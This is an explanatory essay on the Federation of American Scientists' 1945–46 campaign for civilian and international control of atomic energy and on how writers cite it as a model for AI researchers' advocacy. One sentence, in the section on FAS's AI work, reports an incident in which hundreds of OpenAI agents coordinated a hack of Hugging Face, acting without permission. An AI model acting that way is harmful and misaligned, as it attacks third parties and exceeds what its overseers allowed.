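# The Federation of American Scientists as a Precedent for AI Researchers' Political Advocacy

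## What the atomic scientists campaigned for and what became law

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a policy organisation in Washington. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, founded it in late 1945. In its first year, its members campaigned for a civilian commission to run atomic energy in the United States in place of the armed forces, and for an authority above national governments to hold the materials and plants from which any country could make bombs. Congress enacted much of the first proposal in August 1946, but the second had failed at the United Nations by early 1947. Some writers and campaigners now present the episode to AI researchers as a model for their own political work, and others cite it as a warning.

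### From the laboratories to Washington

The Manhattan Project's scientists worked at several secret sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the "Met Lab") did the early reactor work, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. During the war, a few scientists, including Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and James Franck, appealed unsuccessfully to their governments about how to use and control the weapon. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, far more of their colleagues took up the issue, and scientists at each of the three sites formed an association.

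William Higinbotham, a physicist who had built timing circuits for the first bomb test, left a first-hand account of the Los Alamos group, and his daughter edited it. According to *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Higinbotham and Schletter, 2015), about sixty people came to the first large meeting on 20 August 1945, and about five hundred came on 30 August to found the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. By then the organisers had decided that international control of atomic energy should be their only issue.

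The scientists argued that there was no secret to keep, because scientists anywhere could work out how to make a bomb now that they knew one was possible, and that no defence could prevent great devastation. They concluded that the world needed some common control over atomic energy. Edward Teller, later the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, accepted the first two points but rejected the conclusion because he considered it political, not technical. Szilard replied, in a remark that reached Los Alamos second-hand, that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are. The scientists were right on the technical side. General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, was telling the public that the Soviet Union would need fifteen years to build a bomb. The scientists said a few years, and the first Soviet test came in 1949.

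At the War Department's request, the associations said little in public for two months. By 31 October, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard book on the movement. The federation took its present name in January 1946 and elected Higinbotham its first chairman. He thought the members chose him because he lacked Szilard's strong beliefs and could help people reach agreement.

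The movement's members were mostly young and fairly junior. Of the twenty-three delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, Drueding counts six who were thirty-five or older. The movement included some famous scientists, such as the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon, and Albert Einstein chaired a separate committee that raised money for it. But the scientists who already had influence with the government stayed out: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton, James Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos.

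By 1948 FAS had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. Its founders' stated aims were international control of atomic energy, its peaceful use, the public promotion of science, and the freedom and integrity of scientists and their research. In practice, FAS says elsewhere, its early work focused on getting an atomic energy law that secured civilian control and international cooperation, and on teaching the public about the atom.

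### The May–Johnson bill

The associations became lobbyists because of a bill that two War Department lawyers had drafted from a wartime proposal by Conant and Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, and President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

The May–Johnson bill put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator to run it day to day. The bill neither required nor forbade military officers in those two posts. The commission would have custody of ores, plants, stocks, technical information and patents, and full power over all research involving nuclear fission, on any scale. It could declare anything secret. Breaking its security rules carried up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while passing on information with intent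 to harm the United States carried thirty years and $300,000.

Scientists at Chicago inferred from the bill that the administrator would decide most things, because the commissioners had other jobs. They expected him to be an Army man with a Navy man as his deputy. They also feared that wartime secrecy would become permanent, which would slow research and leave voters unable to judge what the government was doing. According to Drueding, they were most alarmed that the bill made no allowance for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge association imagined that a foreign scientist would respond, "Those fellows over in the States are getting ready to bomb us."

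Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence nonetheless backed the bill. All three sat on the panel that had advised the government on the bomb, and on 11 October they signed a telegram for public release calling the bill the product of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton, the panel's fourth member, did not sign. Oppenheimer argued mainly that a law was needed soon, because laboratory work was stalling without one and a domestic system would give diplomats something to build on. But he also told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill". A wise commission could therefore work with almost complete freedom, he said, but he did not know whether the commission would be wise.

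So both sides saw the same broad powers and differed over who could be trusted with them. Drueding traces much of this disagreement to the scientists' experience during the war. Those at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under rules that kept each group from knowing what the others were doing, and they came out of the war hostile to military management. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists with clearance could talk freely to one another. His former staff were readier to believe him when he said that he was improving the bill from within and that public opposition would hurt. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when Szilard brought copies of the bill there, was an exception. He wrote to Higinbotham that his confidence in the four panel members was shaken and that he believed they had been "duped".

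### The lobbying campaign

May held one day of public hearings on the bill, on 9 October, and Groves, Bush and Conant were among those who testified in favour. Szilard, Urey and Condon protested, and scientists began coming to Washington to meet members of Congress. By 15 October several of them were working out of a hotel. The federation that followed had a small office and one secretary.

The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, joined the scientists in supporting civilian control, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists also gave lectures, wrote for magazines, spoke on the radio and, in 1946, published a book of essays, *One World or None*. Reporters found it strange to see physicists in politics. Time's *The Atomic Age* said the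 scientists behaved "as if they were the world's guilty men" and reported that some talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown.

May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill and Compton criticised its security provisions. The House committee began revising the bill. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed it with a parliamentary manoeuvre, as Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* records. Truman's staff then sent him an analysis criticising the bill, and he withdrew his support before the end of the year.

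### The McMahon Act

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile become chair of a new Senate committee on atomic energy. He appointed Condon as its scientific adviser, and the transcript of the 28 November hearing in the U.S. Senate's *Atomic Energy* (1945) lists Condon in that role. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute for May–Johnson. It called for five full-time commissioners and had no exemption allowing serving officers to join them. Groves objected to nearly all of it. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he thought the security provisions were weak and the military presence too small, expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people, and wanted the armed forces to keep the atomic weapons.

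McMahon presented the choice between the two bills as one between civilian and military control, a framing that has lasted but was partly campaign rhetoric. May–Johnson also provided for a commission on which civilians could hold every post, and historians at the Department of Energy write that American policymakers had expected from the end of the war to hand the project's plants to a largely civilian body. Drueding, who sympathises with the scientists, concedes that the bill was not an overt military power grab. The bills differed more narrowly, on whether officers could hold the top jobs, whether the commissioners would be present often enough to overrule them, and how much the commission could keep secret.

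The scientists lost the fight over secrecy. On 16 February 1946, while the Senate committee was still working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told the senators in closed session that a British physicist had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. The committee rewrote the section called "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". The new section created a class of "restricted data" covering everything about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it until the government chose to release it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death, whereas the harshest prison term in the May–Johnson bill had been thirty years.

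At Groves's urging, Vandenberg also won an amendment that restored a role for the armed forces through a Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to keep the committee informed, and the committee could make recommendations but had no final authority, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016).

The Senate passed the amended bill on 1 June by a unanimous voice vote. The House added changes and passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. A conference of the two chambers then removed most of the House's changes. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

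| | May–Johnson bill (October 1945) | McMahon Act as signed (August 1946) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Part-time, under which a full-time administrator and deputy run daily business | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Officers may be administrator or deputy | Military Liaison Committee, which advises |
| Secrecy | Commission decides what is secret | All weapons information secret unless released |
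| Heaviest penalty | Thirty years and $300,000 | Death |

The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that the first draft reflected the project scientists' views, with its stress on research and openness, but that late changes thwarted some of their goals. This is more accurate than the National WWII Museum's account, which counts looser limits on sharing scientific knowledge among the scientists' gains. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. The secrecy section even cut off Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb under wartime agreements that the Senate had never seen. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the Senate had seen those agreements.

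The scientists did win a civilian commission in charge of both weapons and peaceful research, and national laboratories that gave universities access to reactors and accelerators too expensive for any of them to build. But the Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman left almost the whole stockpile with the commission, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military came to hold nearly all of it.

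### International control and the Baruch Plan

Most of the movement saw the domestic law as a means to another end. The main points that *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) attributes to the scientists all concern other countries: the United States could not keep a monopoly, nobody could build an effective defence, and an arms race would probably end in the destruction of civilisation.

The diplomacy began well in Moscow in December 1945, when the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, on condition that it answer in matters of security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, then chaired a committee to work out what the United States should propose. The committee gave the drafting to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer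 was one of them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes the panel's members as consultants to the State Department, though some essays on AI forums call Oppenheimer FAS's representative. He had also spent the previous autumn trying to quiet the movement's campaign against May–Johnson.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 followed Oppenheimer's lead. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, including the materials and plants needed for weapons, rather than let each country run its own industry and send inspectors to look for cheating. Part of the reasoning was that an agency that only policed others would fall behind technically and fail to recognise a threat when one arose, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan. The report deliberately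 left out any mention of punishment to avoid signalling distrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of the report but made one major change: violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty banning the possession, production and use of atomic weapons first and measures to ensure compliance afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither government changed its position in the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December. Token debate continued into 1948, but nobody expected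 anything to come of it.

Evidence in the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an American official history based on American records, suggests that the talks failed less because of Baruch's penalties than because each side wanted the other to go first. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The aide concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. The Americans were sending their conventional forces home and would not give up the bomb until adequate controls were in place. A milder plan would still have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States had several.

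### Scientists in later arms control

By the late 1940s many of the movement's members had lost faith in international control. Charles Ferguson, a later president of FAS, writes in the federation's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* that some came to think the United States needed atomic weapons to contain the Soviet Union, and that leading physicists split openly in 1949 and 1950 over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Loyalty investigations further reduced the movement's membership. By 1950, Drueding writes, political trouble and a lack of money had more or less shut the movement down, though FAS survived.

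Scientists achieved more a generation later, and the usual example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The treaty rested on the counterintuitive idea that such defences speed up the arms race and give both sides more reason to fire early in a crisis. If one country can stop a weakened counter-attack, its rival has to worry that it might strike first, destroy most of the rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that are left. The rival's safest response is to build more missiles. The treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites, with a hundred interceptors at each.

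In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this reasoning to an American epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim. In his account, scientists and civilian strategists developed the theory in the 1950s and early 1960s, won over officials in Washington, and brought it to Soviet colleagues through official talks and private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. Premier Alexei Kosygin was unconvinced when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the case to him in 1967, because he saw nothing wrong with a country defending itself. His government signed the treaty five years later, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

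Some of the people were the same as in 1945. Higinbotham went to Pugwash meetings and sessions of the arms talks, though in old age he judged that he and his friends had had only "some minor successes". Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos and served on Einstein's fundraising committee, co-wrote a widely read technical case against missile defence in 1968. But the experts Adler describes worked largely as government advisers and consultants, close to the position that Oppenheimer had held in 1945 and that the founders of FAS had distrusted. In 1969, FAS itself had an annual budget of about $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff.

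## Who holds the atomic scientists up as a model for AI researchers

People who recommend the atomic scientists to AI researchers mostly do so in short opinion essays, and they rarely spell out the whole argument. Pieced together, it runs like this:

1. People who build a dangerous technology have the knowledge, and therefore the duty, to help society control it.
2. When the atomic scientists organised, they changed policy.
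3. AI researchers are in a relevantly similar position.
4. So AI researchers should organise, and can expect results.

The conclusion claims both that AI researchers have a duty to organise and that they can expect results if they do. They might have that duty even if the atomic scientists had achieved nothing, but whether they can expect results depends on the history. Most of the essays discuss duty much more than results.

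According to the Federation of American Scientists, its founders believed they had a duty, as experts and as citizens, to educate Americans about the dangers of the atomic age, and one of their aims was "to counter misinformation with scientific fact".

### Hansen's three lessons

John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest case. In his July 2023 Atlantic article, *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, he draws three lessons from the Met Lab.

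Hansen begins by saying that nobody can take back scientific knowledge once someone has it. His example is the letter in which Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was within reach and that Hitler's scientists knew it. He calls the letter the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility.

The next lesson is that society can still regulate the effects of a discovery. By 1943 the main work on the bomb had moved to other sites, which left the Chicago scientists time to think about its use. They wanted to show Japan the bomb's power and give it a chance to surrender before any attack with it. They also wanted to end official secrecy, avert an arms race and design international institutions.

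Finally, Hansen says that civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology, in an open democratic process. He cites the scientists' campaign for the McMahon Act and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Met Lab scientists edited and published. He names the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, one of the local groups, but not FAS.

Hansen then extends the complaint about military secrecy to companies. Private laboratories and executives now make many decisions about new technology out of public view. He thinks that private ownership of scientific ideas slows research just as Army secrecy did, and that private decision-making takes away the public's right to a say in ethical choices. He is concerned with genetic engineering as well as AI, and his AI examples are machines that decide whether to use force or launch a retaliatory nuclear strike. The comparison doesn't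 settle whether publishing everything about a dangerous technology would be safe. The atomic scientists could ask for openness partly because they believed that foreign scientists would work out the bomb anyway.

He gives a generous account of the results, crediting the scientists with the McMahon Act and with later test bans and arms control agreements. He also writes that the regime they fostered helped prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war after 1945. He leaves out the failure of international control and the Act's secrecy section, which gave the scientists the opposite of what he says they wanted. The long absence of nuclear war also has a well-known rival explanation. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) writes that the bomb itself has plausibly limited the risk of another world war, because direct conflict between nuclear powers could be suicidal.

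### Refusal, resignation and Pugwash

In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, Y Cooper, a mathematician at the University of Notre Dame who studies deep learning, holds up two individual scientists as models and does not mention FAS. The 2024 Nobel prizes honoured both AI research and Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Cooper takes the coincidence as a warning that AI researchers pay too little attention to what their work could do. Cooper's models are Lise Meitner, who refused to join the Manhattan Project, and Joseph Rotblat, who left it. Rotblat later co-founded the Pugwash conferences and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

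Cooper sees some people who have worked in AI as successors to the atomic scientists. Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI, and Suchir Balaji from OpenAI, over their companies' use of copyrighted work. Meredith Whittaker spoke up at Google in 2018 for employees who opposed Project Maven, a Defense Department contract for AI to help target drones. Neither resignation concerned catastrophic risk from AI. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not slow work on the bomb. The Google employees acted together, and the company dropped the project as they had asked. But they put pressure on their employer, whereas FAS took its case to Congress.

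Two essays from late 2026 disagree about how much power the bomb's makers had. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Michael Posner (2026), who directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University, writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew the risks better than anyone but "felt impotent" to impose limits, and that AI engineers are now raising similar alarms. He opens with the letter that Hansen praises, but says it set off a race that ended at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), published in Common Dreams on 4 December, argues that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound moral and political responsibility.

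Both essays appeal to the Manhattan Project's scientists in general, and part of their disagreement depends on which years are meant. Posner's description fits the war years, when Szilard, Franck and Bohr failed to influence policy, better than the later campaign against the May–Johnson bill. The disagreement matters because people can hardly have a duty to control something they cannot affect.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has also pointed to the years before Hiroshima. He said in 2023 that people need to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before anyone built the bomb, according to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. His advice about timing is sensible, but the wartime appeals failed, so this part of the history is the weakest evidence that scientists can expect results.

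An essay in Fortune (2024) proposed a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists", at which no more than two dozen researchers from the leading countries would draw up a framework of safeguards. Companies would adopt the framework voluntarily, and governments would enforce it only where necessary. The essay presents this as an approach that worked for nuclear technology, but Congress had already put atomic energy under a government commission in 1946, eleven years before Pugwash began.

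Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026, and that on 16 July more than a dozen of the laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons. The assembly warned that combining the two technologies is rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. It urged world leaders to halt both arms races and called on the public to mobilise. The signatories have the standing of Nobel laureates, whereas most of the founders of FAS were young and junior, and people listened to them because they had built the bomb.

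### Comparisons with FAS by name

Writers on AI forums compare present-day campaigners with FAS by name. One comparison likens FAS and Einstein's fundraising committee to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development in 2023, and PauseAI, a protest group. The lesson drawn is that AI campaigners should use the attention they have now, before national rivalry takes over the subject. Newspapers were sympathetic to the atomic scientists in 1945 and 1946, but came to accept the case for American nuclear superiority as the Cold War set in. The groups' aims are more alike than their memberships, since FAS began as an association of people who had built the atomic bomb.

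Some forum users also argue that the atomic scientists had no concrete plan when Hiroshima made the public listen, and that AI campaigners need one ready before a comparable moment of alarm. Some of the history supports this. In October 1945 the scientists had no bill of their own to offer against the War Department's, and more than two months passed before McMahon introduced an alternative. Work on world government was even slower. According to Inkstick, four Oak Ridge scientists wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics for their opinions. They received more than a hundred replies and compiled their final report in 1947, by which time the Baruch Plan had failed.

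But preparation did not decide either outcome. The War Department drafted its bill first and still lost. The American government had the detailed Acheson–Lilienthal plan three months before the United Nations talks on international control opened, but the talks failed because neither side would make the first concession. An earlier plan from the scientists would have met the same obstacle.

### What FAS says and does about AI

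FAS uses its own history more modestly, to explain why it works on AI. In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave it $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk. In *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), FAS's chief executive, Daniel Correa, said that FAS was founded to understand and respond to the ways new technology will change the world, and that the bomb's inventors created it "to ensure the voice of objective science was at the policy table". He did not tell AI researchers to organise as the founders had.

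His description also leaves out that the founders, besides offering expertise, took sides on a bill and on foreign policy.

The project brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists the workshops' memos on nuclear command and control, military uses of AI, biological risks, cyber attacks and artificial general intelligence. The final report, *Converging Risks*, came out in May 2026 and assesses each danger by its threat, vulnerability and consequence. FAS marked the publication with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, according to its press release (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It gave awards to a Republican and a Democratic senator, a young activist, an actor and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the frontier AI companies.

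Angela Kellett of FAS summed up the findings that August in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). She wrote that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks, rather than simply adding a new category. Her summary emphasizes how AI affects nuclear, biological and cyber dangers.

By October, FAS was also writing about AI systems that act without permission. *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announced a group of AI safety policy fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants. Clara Langevin, who wrote the announcement, cited an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fellows' job is to turn such worries into detailed policy, for example on how the government should evaluate the models it uses. FAS had published a policy proposal of this kind a month earlier,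 *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It objects that safety claims about AI still rely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they select.

Langevin argues that no single proposal can deal with all the risks from AI. The atomic scientists' movement had a narrower agenda and campaigned mainly for domestic civilian control and international control of atomic energy.

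### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want to copy the wartime bomb project itself, in which a government raced to build a weapon before a rival could. The US Department of Energy has used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the race for AI supremacy. The scientists' campaign began only after the bomb project had succeeded, and it aimed partly to prevent another race.

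*No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay in Common Dreams, argues that the Manhattan Project should serve as a warning. It says that fear of a German bomb kept the scientists working after Germany had abandoned its own effort, and that wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent. The essay quotes Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan and Rotblat's later regrets, but does not mention FAS.

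Tallarita uses the same years to explain why people build things they believe could destroy civilisation. He concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligent AI if it is feasible, partly for the reasons that moved the bomb's makers. His conclusion is discouraging for anyone who hopes researchers will refuse to build it, but it is little help in judging whether they could win laws afterwards, as FAS tried to do.

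Some people also propose copying nuclear agencies. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). A person could favour either without thinking that scientists should lobby for it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

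### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement has become the main rival model for AI campaigners. It began in 1980 with a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She called on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

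Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends the nuclear freeze movement as a model to people who want to stop AI companies from racing to replace human beings with machines. He thinks it succeeded because its demand was simple, ambitious and bilateral. Earlier campaigns had used technical arguments against single weapons and asked one side to act alone. In 1980, activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Ronald Reagan carried those districts, but 59 per cent of their voters approved the freeze. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982, an estimated million people marched to Central Park in New York.

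Lovely draws on a history by Henry Maar, who credits the freeze with opening up a debate that men with technical degrees had long dominated and considers religious groups the freeze's most significant backers. For AI researchers, this is nearly the reverse of the lesson from 1945, because the founders of FAS asked to be heard because of their expertise, while anyone could understand the freeze and campaign for it. The two movements still used overlapping methods, since Forsberg was an expert and women's clubs and unions supported the atomic scientists.

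A mass campaign already uses the word "freeze". The group Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October 2026, with partners that included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Its organisers want "the people", not technology executives, to decide the future of AI.

Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacks the model in the conservative magazine *National Review*. He calls the people who want to freeze AI its most dogmatic opponents and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Conservatives objected in the 1980s that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and leave Moscow with little reason to bargain. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* also argues against stopping AI but is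 less dismissive, granting that AI carries immense risks while denying that the AI safety movement's ideas can meaningfully reduce them.

The freeze movement was undoubtedly large, but its effect on policy is harder to establish. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did agree in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles, but supporters of Reagan's military build-up credit the build-up for that treaty. Lovely's figures are good evidence that a simple demand can win votes and draw large protests, but weaker evidence that governments will then meet it. Forsberg also took care to propose a freeze that would bind both superpowers. A freeze on American AI companies alone would be one-sided, and much more exposed to Krauthammer's charge.

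## How much influence the scientists had, and the warnings drawn from it

The atomic scientists' effect on policy is as disputed as the nuclear freeze's. In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2021), a case study for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that the scientists failed to influence the decisions they cared about. They conclude that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ..." (quoted in *Linkpost*, Lauro Langosco's 2022 review of the study). They think prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough, because the people in charge can ignore someone who has all four.

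### Private appeals during the war

Their best evidence is the case of Niels Bohr, whose fame among physicists was second only to Einstein's. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned at Los Alamos that the Americans were well on their way to a bomb. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping this would build enough trust to prevent an arms race after the war. He put the idea to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. Churchill was hostile from the start and told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", according to the physicist Frank von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and that Churchill would probably come round. The next month, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders secretly agreed to keep the project hidden,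 continue developing atomic weapons after the war and put Bohr under surveillance.

It is unclear whether Roosevelt meant what he told Bohr. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt of the idea and that Churchill then blocked it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the early attempts to govern atomic energy, think that Bohr had little effect on the president beyond making himself look like a security risk. Roosevelt had a reputation for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections later with people he trusted. The Hyde Park agreement fits Zaidi and Dafoe's account better. If they are right, a friendly meeting with a president is weak evidence of influence.

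Szilard had trouble getting a meeting. According to CERN Courier, he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 about the long-term consequences of the bomb, and Einstein wrote to urge the president to see him. Roosevelt died in April before the memorandum reached him. Szilard then approached Truman through the new president's old associates in Kansas City, according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him. Szilard also tried to persuade Oppenheimer, who disagreed with him. In July, he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the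 bomb until Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. Ord writes that the petition was sent through Byrnes and never reached the president.

The Chicago scientists tried official channels too. In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues, Szilard among them, sent a report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They predicted that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first. Stimson's advisory committee asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether any demonstration could be as effective as bombing in making Japan surrender. The four replied, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". As von Hippel points out, the question left out what the Soviet government would conclude from a surprise attack,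 which was what worried Franck's group.

The Franck Report failed partly because other physicists gave the government different advice. The government had chosen those physicists and the question put to them, but it did follow their advice, so the report's failure is not quite a case of statesmen ignoring scientists.

Taken literally, Burja and Lerangis's conclusion is also too strong. Vannevar Bush did not decide American atomic diplomacy, but in November 1945 he wrote a plan for international control in stages, and Byrnes adopted a modified version the next month. In 1940 Bush had also needed a meeting of less than ten minutes to persuade Roosevelt to set up a wartime research agency, after first winning over people in the military, Congress and the White House. Palladium attributes his success to a better understanding of how the government worked, better social standing and organisation,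 and his willingness to leave most policy to generals and politicians. This fits the weaker thesis that Langosco accepts, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they are dealing with. He is sympathetic to the claim that they must make the decisions themselves, but not fully convinced.

A commenter on Langosco's review doubts that Bohr and Szilard were naive and thinks they failed because the task was so hard. The commenter's counterexamples are the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The commenter argues that the experts behind these were no more influential than Bohr and Szilard, but that their conclusions were closer to what governments wanted. Langosco agrees. This view is only slightly more hopeful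 than Burja and Lerangis's, because it implies that scientists succeed mainly where officials are already inclined to agree with them.

These wartime appeals were all made in private. The bomb was secret, so Bohr and Szilard could not go to the newspapers or to Congress, and one unpersuaded official could end an appeal. After Hiroshima the scientists could make their case publicly, so their earlier failures are poor evidence of what FAS could do.

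### What the public campaign changed

Some thirty scientists came to Washington between October and December 1945. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, writes that they built "influence in excess of their numbers". Even Palladium concedes that the campaign for civilian control worked "to an extent", though it put civilians in charge and not scientists. Groves was so angry about the Atomic Energy Act that he speculated Szilard had written it. Von Hippel simply calls the outcome a success, and adds that the scientists' influence soon faded as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching.

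The scientists' best claim to influence is that they stopped the May–Johnson bill from passing quickly. The administration backed the bill in early October, and without the protests from the laboratories it might well have become law that autumn.

Later events depended more on other people. Truman dropped the bill after his own staff criticised it, and nobody can say how far the scientists' campaign prompted that criticism. The scientists were also appealing to a long American tradition of keeping soldiers under civilian authority, which gave McMahon's slogan much of its force. In 1945 Americans were also tired of war and wanted the troops home. Liberals and progressives mostly favoured civilian control, while conservatives mostly preferred to give the military a larger role.

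The spring of 1946 is a useful test of the scientists' influence, because they were still organised but the public mood had changed. News of the Soviet spy ring in February caught them unprepared, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that the scientists never developed an effective response. They could not stop the Senate committee from writing strict secrecy into McMahon's bill. This suggests that they had real influence while a committee chairman, the president's staff and much of the public tended to agree with them, and much less once that changed.

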